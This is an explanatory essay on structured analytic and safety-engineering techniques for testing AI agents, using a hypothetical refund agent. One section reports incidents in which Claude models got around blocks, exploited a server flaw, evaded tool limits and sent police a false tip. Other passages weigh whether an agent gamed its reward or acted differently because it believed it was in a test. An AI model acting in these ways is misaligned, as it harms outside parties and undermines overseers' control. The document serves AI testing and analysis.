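General reviews of the structured techniques provide little of the missing evidence. Artner and colleagues proposed that agencies periodically review their finished reports in depth, and piloted the idea with interviews and a sample of documents. They regarded the results as an illustration of how an evaluation could work, not as a definitive conclusion about the techniques. Even a large review of this kind could mislead, because careful analysts may be more likely to choose a structured technique, and their reports might have been better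 anyway.

Stephen Coulthart was more favourable in *An Evidence-Based Evaluation of 12 Core Structured Analytic Techniques* (2017). He rated the evidence for analysis of competing hypotheses as highly credible, but later experiments have not supported that rating. That technique also has a different purpose from the key-assumptions check.

In the sharpest criticism, *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argue that designers of these techniques treat each bias as if it had only one direction. A technique meant to reduce overconfidence can push people into underconfidence, and an agency that measures neither will not notice. David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared about 1,500 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports with what happened and found that the analysts were already underconfident. An exercise that made those analysts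 doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse.

A key-assumptions check can correct overconfidence, but it can also make a team too pessimistic. Suppose a conclusion depends on eight independent assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true. The probability that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so people who feel 95% sure of the conclusion because they feel 95% sure of each part are overconfident. Writing out the list corrects this. But if the team adds twelve more assumptions that the conclusion doesn't really need, such as the reliability of a backup that matters only if two other safeguards fail, the same calculation gives 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The team has become too pessimistic without learning anything new about the system. The final step of the CIA's procedure, cutting the list to what must be true, is important because it guards against this error.

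Chang and colleagues also question splitting one judgment into many small ones. Each part needs its own judgment call, and they suspect that the extra calls add more random error than they remove. The shop could look for this error with little effort by having two teams run the check separately on the same launch plan. If one team labels the courier data "supported" and the other labels it "unsupported", the labels depend heavily on who runs the check.

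Both arguments concern the accuracy of a final judgment, so neither shows that the check fails to find problems. A team can use a list of weak assumptions to choose tests without making any numerical estimates. If the team overcorrects when using the list this way, it wastes testing time or launches a sound product late.

### Giving someone the job of disagreeing

In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticises a plan and its assumptions, without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason proposed for business planning in 1969, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposing assumptions. The two sides debate, and the group bases its decision on the assumptions that survive. For the refund agent, a devil's advocate would attack the claim that $200 is a safe limit. A team using dialectical inquiry might assume that fraudsters will find the agent's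 weak points within a week, and draw up a plan in which the agent only prepares cases for employees.

Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation that nobody criticised. The results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Many of the experiments used numerical forecasting tasks with known answers, which made accuracy easy to measure but bore little resemblance to a search for unknown failures. The comparison also favoured devil's advocacy, because people who received only a report had less to think about than those who also received a critique.

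A 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan is closer to the key-assumptions check because it measured assumptions directly. Groups worked on a business case using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy, or ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. The first two methods produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions, perhaps because it is hard to build an opposing plan without noticing the first plan's assumptions.

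This is the best experimental reason to expect some benefit from the key-assumptions check, but it is indirect because judges rated the quality of the assumptions and nobody could find out which were false. The consensus groups also followed a procedure of their own. Their members reported more satisfaction, more acceptance of the decision and more desire to keep working together. If a company runs a conflict exercise before every release, its staff may start to avoid them.

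### Appointed critics and real dissenters

Everyone in a group knows that an appointed critic is playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether this matters in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some participants faced a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others faced someone assigned to argue it. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. In a companion study, Nemeth and colleagues found that an advocate could lead people to think of new arguments for the position they already held. A product team might leave such a meeting more confident that it had dealt with the objections, without having learned anything.

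People tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) similarly found that real disagreement within a group prevented this better than an appointed critic did. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three, whose members either all favoured the same option or disagreed from the start. They told some groups of each kind to use devil's advocacy.

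Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, so a group had to combine what its members knew to identify the best candidate. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that initially disagreed chose the best one significantly more often, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the case more intensively.

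Dissent, like a premortem, mostly brings out what people in the room already know, so somebody still has to test the agent. The shop should look for a real sceptic before it assigns someone to argue against the launch. If the fraud manager privately thinks the launch is a mistake, she is a better choice to lead the key-assumptions check than a colleague chosen as critic by lot. If everyone really favours the launch, an appointed critic is probably still better than none, given Schwenk's results.

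### An example from AI testing

Recent incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show what such a critic might have questioned. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link shorteners to get round limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies.

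On 18 July, in a case that became notorious, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

A test team in that position would plausibly have relied on the assumptions below.

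| Assumption | What happened | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tests affect no real website or person. | It failed. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site. | The model submits any form, or contacts an address outside an approved list. |
| A model that meets a block will stop. | It failed. Claude found other routes to restricted data and around the limits of its tool. | A refused request precedes a different attempt to get the same data. |
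| Staff will notice errors quickly. | It failed in Philadelphia, where police heard nothing for months. | Staff take more than a day to find a harmless error that a colleague planted. |
| Mistakes made in tests do little damage. | It held in the cases found so far, by Anthropic's account. | An outsider complains, or the model does something nobody can undo. |

The first assumption in the table needs qualifying. The Haiku task involved real web pages by design, so its designers cannot have believed that the model would stay away from them. They may have assumed only that an example task on a random page would be harmless. Someone with no knowledge of language models could see that this would be false for some pages, such as one with a form that goes to the police.

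In other tests, the broader assumption failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A team that had listed "no internet access" as an assumption could have tested it in a minute by trying to load an outside page.

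The second assumption is harder to judge, and whether the check exposed its weakness would depend on who attended. An engineer who has watched agents at work may expect a blocked agent to look for another way in, but one who believes a block will stop an agent will see no reason to challenge the assumption.

As for the third, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police learned of the tip only months later. Anthropic's first search for the cybersecurity incidents also depended on the weak assumption that the company had identified all the transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a further set that contained an incident from January.

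This example reconstructs the four assumptions from known outcomes, and Anthropic's testers may have relied on different ones or questioned some of these. A team working in June could not have known which assumptions to put in a short table. If it had listed 40 and only these three were false, it might have run out of time before reaching them. The example shows that the procedure could have exposed these failures, but it provides no evidence that it would have, or that the same engineers would have missed them in an ordinary conversation.

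A team that finds a weak assumption can act to strengthen it. For example, Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In Dewar's terms, this is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption that tests affect no real website much more likely to be true.

### Written safety arguments

A team cannot check assumptions that exist only in its members' heads, which is one reason to write a safety case. In a safety case, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides safety cases into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

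The shop might claim that its agent rarely pays fraudulent refunds. Its evidence is a test in which the agent paid 4 of 500 fake refund requests. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that fraudsters will behave much like the testers, and that the agent will behave after launch as it did in the test. Most of the assumptions are in this argument. The test result may be accurate while the claim is false, because real fraudsters tell each other what works and the testers never tried doing that.

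A reader who can see the three parts can challenge the connection without rerunning the test. Lee and colleagues identify several assumptions that engineers have traditionally been able to make but that AI systems break. Engineers expect the same input to produce the same output and a certified design to stay the same. But developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier can update a model without the business that uses it knowing. After such an update, the shop's evidence would be about the previous version of its agent.

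A good written argument also states its limits. Anthropic argued in its *2025 pilot risk report* that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The argument excluded harm that people cause intentionally and lesser problems such as flattering users. It would probably also exclude a false police tip, since that leads to no catastrophe. A customer who read the claim as "Claude will not misbehave" would be assuming more than Anthropic claimed.

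Checking is most likely to miss assumptions about things that the writers never thought to include. Anthropic published a broader risk report in February 2026, and later discovered that platforms where contractors chat with its models had been running without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low" and concluded that other, similar problems it doesn't know about are now more likely.

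Checking the February report line by line might not have exposed this, because the contractor platforms weren't in it. It would have been better to start with an independent inventory of every place where the models run, then check whether the safety argument covered each one. The people who ran the contractor platforms were probably the most likely to notice the gap, and a key-assumptions check attended only by the report's writers would have left them out.

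## Analysis of competing hypotheses: explaining behaviour already seen

Premortems and key-assumptions checks are ways to look for failures that have not happened yet. Testers also run into unexpected behaviour and have to work out what caused it. Suppose the online shop is testing its refund agent before launch. Under its instructions, the agent may not refund more than $200 on any order and must pass larger claims to an employee. A tester posing as a customer claims $340 for a coffee machine that never arrived, and the agent pays it as two refunds of $170.

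The agent may have read the limit as applying to each payment. The tool for passing on cases may have failed. The agent may have learned in training that it earns a higher score when it closes a case without passing it on, or it may have concluded that it was in a test and no real money was at stake. The shop needs to know which explanation is right, because a clearer instruction would fix a misreading but would do little about an agent that is trying to raise its score.

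Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is the best-known structured technique for explaining behaviour already seen. Researchers have tested it on working intelligence analysts, with mostly disappointing results, though one part of the method may suit AI testing well.

### Heuer's eight steps

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised ACH for analysts with especially difficult problems. He published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book that grew out of articles he wrote for the agency between 1978 and 1986. He thought most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the evidence fits. It often does, because the same evidence would fit other answers too. ACH makes analysts compare all the answers at once. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* gives these steps:

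1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from people who have different backgrounds. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including assumptions and anything that ought to be there but isn't.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one row at a time and mark whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or irrelevant.
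4. Delete the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
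8. Name future observations that would show events taking a different course.

ACH can't identify a cause that is missing from the list of hypotheses, and it offers little help in making that list beyond brainstorming. Heuer concedes that people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". The shop's team might overlook, for instance, the possibility that the tester's message happened to suggest two payments and the agent agreed.

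Heuer does give one useful piece of advice about the list, which is to keep a hypothesis that lacks evidence until something counts against it. In 1998, U.S. intelligence had reported no indication that India would test nuclear weapons soon, and then India tested them. There would also have been no indication if India was hiding its preparations. Similarly, the shop can't rule out that the agent suspected a test just because no suspicion appears in the logs, since the agent could have acted on it without writing it down.

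### What the scoring rule throws away

Heuer's chapter leaves the notation to the analyst, but later versions use a five-point scale. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, describe ratings that run from −2 for "highly inconsistent" through 0 for neutral to 2 for "highly consistent". Analysts then add up only the negative ratings. The paper gives this example:

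| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | ACH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Hypothesis B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

ACH ranks B above A because B has the smaller total of evidence against it. Four of the five items fit A better than B, but they don't affect the score.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, uses all five. For two hypotheses it can take this form:

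Odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio of item 1 × likelihood ratio of item 2, and so on

An item's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if A is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. (Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that the items are independent of each other once we know which hypothesis is true.)

To apply the rule, suppose the ratings from 2 down to −2 stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These figures are invented, but they are evenly spaced and favour neither hypothesis. The chance of seeing all five items is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.066, if A is true, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.026, if B is true. If A and B started equally likely, A is now two and a half times as likely as B.

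Heuer ignores supporting evidence because anyone can list plenty of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis. Bayes' rule already handles this problem. Evidence that fits hypotheses A and B equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their relative odds. Supporting evidence counts only when it fits one hypothesis better than another, and ACH discards that evidence too.

The method also borrows from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Mandel and colleagues reply that Popper was writing about such universal claims, while intelligence analysts usually ask about particular events, where a single piece of evidence can rarely disprove a hypothesis. The question of what caused the $340 refund is also about a particular event.

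ACH does not account for base rates, meaning how common each explanation is in general, which set the odds before the evidence is considered. If explanations like B had been five times as common as explanations like A, B would end up twice as likely as A in the example. ACH would then have picked the right answer only by luck, because it ignores base rates.

Small differences between raters can also change the outcome. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and three count more strongly against B. All three analysts give A a total of −5. The first uses −2 readily and gives B a total of −6, so A wins. The second gives B two −2s and a −1, which makes a tie. The third is reluctant to use −2 and gives B a total of −3, so B wins. (The paper reverses the first and third verdicts, but the ones given here follow from the totals.) The analysts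 disagree only about where "inconsistent" becomes "highly inconsistent", which the method never defines.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

These arguments are theoretical, and a crude rule might still help people who would otherwise reason badly. Mandel and colleagues tested this with 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half took their organisation's ACH training before using the method in the experiment. The other half could work however they liked and took the training afterwards, so the experiment compared ACH with unstructured expert judgment.

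The analysts read about a man from an invented region called Zuma and had to judge which of four tribes he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 features were in each tribe, and which six of those features the man had. For instance, 90% of the Conda and the Dengo were under 40, compared with 10% of the Acanda and the Bango. In the story, the man was given a truth serum, so there was no doubt about his answers.

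Because every number was available, the researchers could calculate a correct answer with Bayes' rule, treating the features as independent. The man had a 46% chance of being Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. If we ignored the base rates (the relative sizes of the tribes), Acanda would come first at about 36%, narrowly ahead of Conda. It comes last because only 5% of the population is Acanda.

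| | With ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the four probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with the true usefulness of the features | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one, so analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the others by 21. With only 25 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). The 95% confidence interval runs from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The result is therefore compatible with at most a very small benefit from ACH on this task, though it doesn't prove that ACH does harm.

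Neither group did well. Assigning 25% to each tribe without reading the file would have given an error of about 0.135, lower than the average analyst's error with or without ACH. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the poor accuracy in both groups may matter more than the difference between them.

ACH's one large advantage was in judging evidence. The analysts rated how useful each feature was for identifying the tribe. Ratings from those who used ACH corresponded far more closely to how much each feature really improves the chance of naming the right tribe (p < 0.001). But this didn't lead to better answers. In the control group, people who judged the features well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while in the ACH group the two were almost unrelated.

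Mandel and colleagues tentatively suggest that working across the rows usefully makes analysts ask what they can learn from each item, but that ACH's only method for then combining the items is to add up the minuses.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Much of the error came from probabilities that added up to more than 100%. For example, an analyst might answer 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%. Mandel and colleagues replaced each set of answers with the closest set that adds up to 100%, in this case 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. Dividing each probability by the total instead cut it slightly further, to 0.13.

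When the researchers also averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, the error fell to 0.09, 61% below its original level. Averaging the answers of as few as three analysts gave much of this gain.

The 61% reduction in error overstates the analysts' knowledge, because averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount. Averages of random answers approach 25% for each tribe, and the correct answers happened to be fairly close to that. However, averaging also made the analysts' ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it did not do for the random answers, so the analysts did have some real knowledge that averaging brought out.

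The first correction is to make the probabilities add up to 100%. If a test team rates four rival explanations at 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, it should divide each figure by 1.8 before anyone bases a decision on it. This takes a minute and requires no training, and in this experiment it did more for accuracy than ACH did.

### What the analysts actually did

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. Most of the ACH group had not followed the method. Only 5 of the 25 relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as they had been trained to do, while 19 counted evidence both for and against.

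Twenty of the 25 analysts in the control group reorganised the information without prompting. Four made lists and 16 drew tables. Fourteen of the tables had the tribes across the top and the features down the side, which is the layout Heuer recommends.

The experiment compared ACH training with the analysts' own methods, which often included a table, so it can't show whether tables help. It also isn't a clean test of the scoring rule, because most people ignored the rule. It is a fair test of the choice a manager faces, which is whether to pay for half a day of ACH training and tell staff to use the method.

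The training did change how people worked. Dhami and colleagues found that 15 of the ACH group checked how sensitive their conclusion was to critical items, compared with 1 in the control group, and 20 took some account of which evidence was diagnostic, compared with 8. But only 3 of the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 13 of the control group. The ACH group may have learned to leave base rates out because the procedure has no step for them. The right tribe was picked by 9 of 25 analysts with ACH and 8 of 24 without it.

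The ACH group's conclusions were also less consistent with their own reasoning. All 16 control analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow to the end reached the conclusion it supported, but 9 of 25 in the ACH group did not. Those nine may have decided that the scores were wrong and relied on their own judgment instead.

### Confirmation bias and murkier evidence

Heuer designed ACH mainly to stop people from favouring evidence for what they already believe, so a test of accuracy could miss its main benefit. Lehner and colleagues (2008) tested for this benefit directly by giving people evidence in stages, with early items favouring one explanation and later ones supporting a rival. ACH reduced confirmation bias in people with no experience of analysis but not in those who had some, partly because the experienced people were less biased to begin with. The study had only 24 participants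 across four conditions, too few to put much weight on either result.

Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a 2020 trial, Maegherman and colleagues described a suspect who seemed guilty to 191 law students and let them choose what to investigate. Some had learned ACH, while the rest had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, and they did not differ in how likely they thought he was to be guilty, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using its table.

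One complaint about the Zuma task is that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used less precise evidence. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether people suspected of graffiti were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check with one answer marked "likely" or "highly likely", and tips from two informants whose reliability ranged from complete to unknown.

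These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers measured how consistent people's judgments were. ACH didn't improve consistency on any measure. The six cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair were identical except that the gang member and the street artist had swapped places, so a perfectly consistent person would give mirror-image answers. People who used ACH missed this by 22 percentage points on average and the others by 18, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

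Karvetski and Mandel also found that ACH users gave weight to worthless evidence. Tips from an informant whom a participant had rated as no better than a coin toss should not affect the scores, but they moved the scores about a third as much as conclusive evidence did. This counts against the good result for judging evidence in the Zuma study, where the features came with exact figures. People may be able to tell which evidence is diagnostic when they have exact figures, but not when a source is merely described as "fairly reliable".

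In another experiment from 2020, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin gave people a task in which two of the clues always occurred together, so the second added no information. People using ACH tended to count both in full, and making the overlap more obvious made this error more common. Someone using ACH on software logs can easily make the same error by counting three lines from one crash as three pieces of evidence.

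The layout of the table might also matter. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 161 students and staff at a UK university the same evidence in one of three forms: Heuer's table, the same table turned on its side with a row for each hypothesis, or plain text. In one task, looking only at supporting evidence would lead people to a particular answer. Most people given the sideways table avoided that answer, but most people in the other two groups did not. The evidence about a hypothesis may be easier to weigh when it is all in one row. The three groups were about equally good at noticing when evidence came from a poor source. Turning the table on its side is easy, though this is a single study of mostly young students.

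The same researchers gave Heuer's layout to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without instructing them to use ACH. Two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, and nearly all of these adjusted their answers when the quality of the evidence changed. Nine people considered only the evidence against each hypothesis, as ACH prescribes, and three of them adjusted. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result doesn't support the idea that analysts need a rule to stop them from ignoring contrary evidence.

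Mandel took part in most of the unfavourable experiments, so they are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Whitesmith and Maegherman, working separately, found no benefit either.

### Replies in defence of ACH

Supporters can quote Heuer, who made more modest claims for the scores than later manuals do. He calls a count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and tells analysts that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." He also suggests filling the cells with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which is what Bayes' rule requires. On this reading, critics of the scoring rule are attacking something Heuer treated as optional.

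The reply defends Heuer well, but the experiments still count against the method. The researchers scored people's final judgments, not their tables. If filling in a table helps people think, their judgments should have improved, however they interpreted the totals.

A better objection is that the experiments left out part of ACH. Participants in the Zuma and graffiti studies received the full list of hypotheses and all the evidence, so they didn't have to think of an explanation that others had missed or notice that something was absent. Those steps might have helped with India in 1998. Mandel and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That seems right for weighing evidence, but it doesn't follow for coming up with explanations, which the easy problem didn't require. Nobody has shown that ACH helps people come up with explanations,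 and these experiments didn't test whether it does.

Supporters also value the table as a record. Colleagues can use it to find the exact cell they disagree about, and a reviewer can see a year later why the team dismissed an explanation. These benefits are plausible, and they matter when a company has to explain an incident to a regulator. But any table with the same rows and columns would provide them.

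Training was also short. The analysts had half a day, and the people in the graffiti study had a single slide and instructions along the way. Longer practice might produce better results. But the experiments also don't support the belief organisations held when they adopted ACH, that at worst it would have no effect.

### Scoring the $340 refund

The shop's problem resembles the Zuma task in having a few rival explanations and several clues of varying value. But the Zuma analysts had a fixed file, whereas the shop can create new evidence by running the agent again under different conditions. Identifying which evidence would distinguish between the explanations is therefore more valuable to a test team than to most intelligence analysts, and it was the one thing that ACH users did much better in the Zuma study.

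Suppose the team has four pieces of evidence and rates them on the five-point scale.

| Evidence | Misread instruction | Tool fault | Reward seeking | Belief that it is in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid twice, $170 each time, instead of $340 at once. | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Its notes record both refunds and call each one "within the limit". | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The log for the tool that passes on cases shows no error. | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
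| Asked later, the agent correctly gives the limit as $200 per order. | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **ACH score** | **−2** | **−4** | **−1** | **0** |

The team gives reward seeking a −1 for the notes because it expects an agent gaming its score to be less open about what it did. It gives misreading a −2 for the last item because an agent that misunderstood the limit should have trouble stating it.

ACH ranks the explanation that the agent believed it was being tested highest, because no evidence counts against it. But this explanation avoids a minus in the first two rows only because it predicts so little. An agent that thinks the money is fake might pay once, pay twice or refuse, and it might write anything in its notes. Any explanation vague enough to fit all behaviour has the same advantage in ACH. This is a particular danger with AI systems, since people can explain almost anything a model does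 by supposing that it had a hidden motive.

To apply Bayes' rule, the team can reuse the ratings and their invented probabilities, which run from 0.9 for a 2 down to 0.1 for a −2. It also needs base rates. Suppose the shop has traced 40 earlier cases of forbidden actions to their causes, and 24 came from misread instructions, 10 from tool faults, 4 from reward seeking and 2 from the agent's belief that it was in a test.

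| | Misread instruction | Tool fault | Reward seeking | Belief that it is in a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing all four items | 0.073 | 0.008 | 0.219 | 0.203 |
| Probability if all four explanations start equal | 15% | 2% | 44% | 40% |
| Base rate | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Probability with base rates | 56% | 3% | 28% | 13% |

ACH and Bayes' rule rank different hypotheses first, even before base rates are included. Bayes' rule puts reward seeking slightly ahead of the belief in a test, because reward seeking predicted the two payments and Bayes' rule counts that as evidence for it. Once base rates are included, misreading ranks first, although ACH ranked it third.

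For the four items, the likelihood ratios of misreading to the belief in a test are 0.9 ÷ 0.5, 0.9 ÷ 0.5, 0.9 ÷ 0.9 and 0.1 ÷ 0.9. Their product is 0.36, so the evidence alone favours the belief in a test by nearly three to one. But misreading was 12 times as common in the earlier cases, so it is still more than four times as likely overall (12 × 0.36 ≈ 4.3).

The team could remove one of ACH's faults by comparing every explanation with the one that best predicts a given item of evidence, and giving a minus to any that predicts it noticeably worse. The belief in a test would then get minuses in the first two rows. If the minuses were proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, adding them up would give the same ranking as Bayes' rule with equal starting odds, so the team would still have to include the base rates.

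Those base rates may be wrong. A broken tool leaves an error message, while an agent that suspects a test may leave no evidence, so the shop's 40 solved cases probably include too many causes that are easy to trace. A new version of the model could also change the proportions. But leaving base rates out amounts to assuming that all four causes are equally common, which the shop has good reason to doubt.

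The 56% figure is also less reliable than it looks. If an agent that misreads a rule while working can still recite it correctly half the time when asked, the 0.1 in the last row should be 0.5, and the probability of misreading rises to 87%. On the other hand, the notes may only restate that there were two payments. If the team drops the notes to avoid counting the same evidence twice, reward seeking becomes the most likely explanation, at 49% against 33% for misreading. Heuer's sixth step checks for this sort of fragility, and it works just as well with Bayes' rule.

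When the ranking depends on one doubtful row, the team should stop adjusting the table and run another test. It could reword the instruction to say "$200 per order in total, however many payments you make" and submit the same claim again. Misreading is currently twice as likely as reward seeking. Suppose the new wording would stop the agent splitting refunds 90% of the time if it had misread the limit, but only 20% of the time if it was seeking a higher score. The odds would then become nine to one in favour of misreading if the splitting stops, and four to one in favour of reward seeking if it continues. The table already shows that checking the tool's log again would not separate the two explanations, because both predict a log without errors.

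This test will show little about whether the agent thought the customer was fake, since an agent that believes no real money is involved might or might not follow a clearer rule. The team would have to vary how realistic the claim looks to find that out. Meanwhile, the team can set the payment system to refuse to pay more than $200 on any order. This would stop the overpayment whatever its cause, but an agent chasing a score may find another way to close cases it should have escalated.

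## Guide words, failure tables and control diagrams from safety engineering

Analysis of competing hypotheses is a way to explain behaviour that has already been observed. Safety engineers often have no behaviour to explain, because they must find the dangers in a chemical plant or an aircraft before anyone switches it on. They work through a drawing of the system and ask the same few questions about every part, so they can't skip a part just because nobody was worried about it.

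That is a good reason to expect these methods to find failures that unaided experts miss. But there is less evidence for this than the methods' long use suggests, because researchers have mostly compared one engineering method with another, and rarely with capable people working without one. An analysis that looks thorough can also make omissions harder to notice.

### Three analyses of one refund

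Suppose a customer tells the shop's refund agent that a parcel never came. The agent looks up the parcel in the courier's tracking service, which returns a status such as "delivered", "in transit" or "lost". If the status is "lost", the agent tells the payment system to refund the order.

In a HAZOP, a team of people with different specialities divides the design into parts and writes down what the designers intend each part to do. The team then applies a set of guide words to each part to identify possible departures from that intention. For each departure that makes sense, it records the causes, the consequences and any existing safeguards, and decides whether somebody needs to act.

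Here the team is examining the tracking status. The designers intend the agent to receive one current status for the right parcel.

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tracking service returns nothing. | The agent assumes the parcel is lost and pays. |
| As well as | The order went out in two parcels, so there are two statuses. | The agent sees one "lost" and refunds the whole order. |
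| Part of | The status is "delivered", with no address. | The agent rejects a claim from someone whose parcel is at a stranger's house. |
| Early | The driver marks the whole load as delivered before starting the round. | The agent rejects an honest claim. |
| Reverse | The courier couldn't find the address and took the parcel back. "Delivered" means delivered to the shop's own warehouse. | The agent refuses to refund a customer who has nothing. |
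| Other than | The customer supplies the tracking number of someone else's lost parcel. | The agent refunds an order that arrived. |

The guide word "reverse" is useful for a tracking status because it sounds absurd. Most people picture parcels travelling towards customers, and "reverse" makes the team consider one going the other way.

Guide words produce departures from the intention, so the team may miss a failure in which everything happens as intended. Suppose the courier marks a parcel "lost" after five days without a scan. Snow closes its main depot for a week, and 600 delayed parcels become "lost" at once. The agent refunds all of them, as the policy requires, but the parcels arrive later. A HAZOP team could find this failure by applying "more" to the number of refunds per day, but only if it had listed that number for examination.

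In an FMEA, the team lists the components, how each can fail, what would cause the failure and what would follow. It then rates each failure mode, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first.

| Component | Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
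|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking service | Returns yesterday's status | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 |
| Agent | Obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| Payment system | Sends one customer's details to another | 9 | 1 | 8 | 72 |

The ratings are invented, but they show a weakness in the calculation. A stale status that costs the shop a few dollars at a time ranks well above a leak of customers' details. A severity of 6 does not mean twice as much harm as a 3, so multiplying the ratings gives a number with no clear meaning. This weakness affects how the failures are ranked but not which failures are listed.

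The agent's row is the hardest part of the list to fill in. Engineers know that a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak. No comparable catalogue exists for a language model, so the team will fill the row with failures it already knows about. The snow failure has no row because every component worked.

In STPA, analysts first list the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that can lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with arrows for commands and feedback. For every command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. Finally, they work out how each of these could happen.

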